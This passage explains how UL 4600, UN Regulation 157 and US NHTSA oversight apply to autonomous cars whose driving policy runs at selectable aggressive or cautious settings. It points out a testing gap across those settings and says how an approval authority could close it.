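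UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test kilometres. If the safety case for a conditioned policy reported tests on only one setting, it would have an obvious gap unless the maker could show that the car never uses another.

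Countries that apply UN vehicle rules require approval before sale. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also limits some behaviour directly. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 m, behind the vehicle ahead, whether its setting is aggressive or cautious. UN negotiators have also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of how the maker manages safety.

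In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection and hardly address driving decisions. NHTSA does not approve a driving style before it reaches customers. It can investigate defects and require recalls, and since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It contacted Tesla about the Mad Max profile after the profile's release.

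None of these documents specifies how many reward settings a maker must test or how to choose them. Their general duties still apply to every style a customer can select, but the maker has to decide how much evidence is enough for each. An approval authority could close much of this gap by asking for a list of the settings the car can use, test results for each in the same scenes and traffic, and proof that the software cannot send the policy any other setting.
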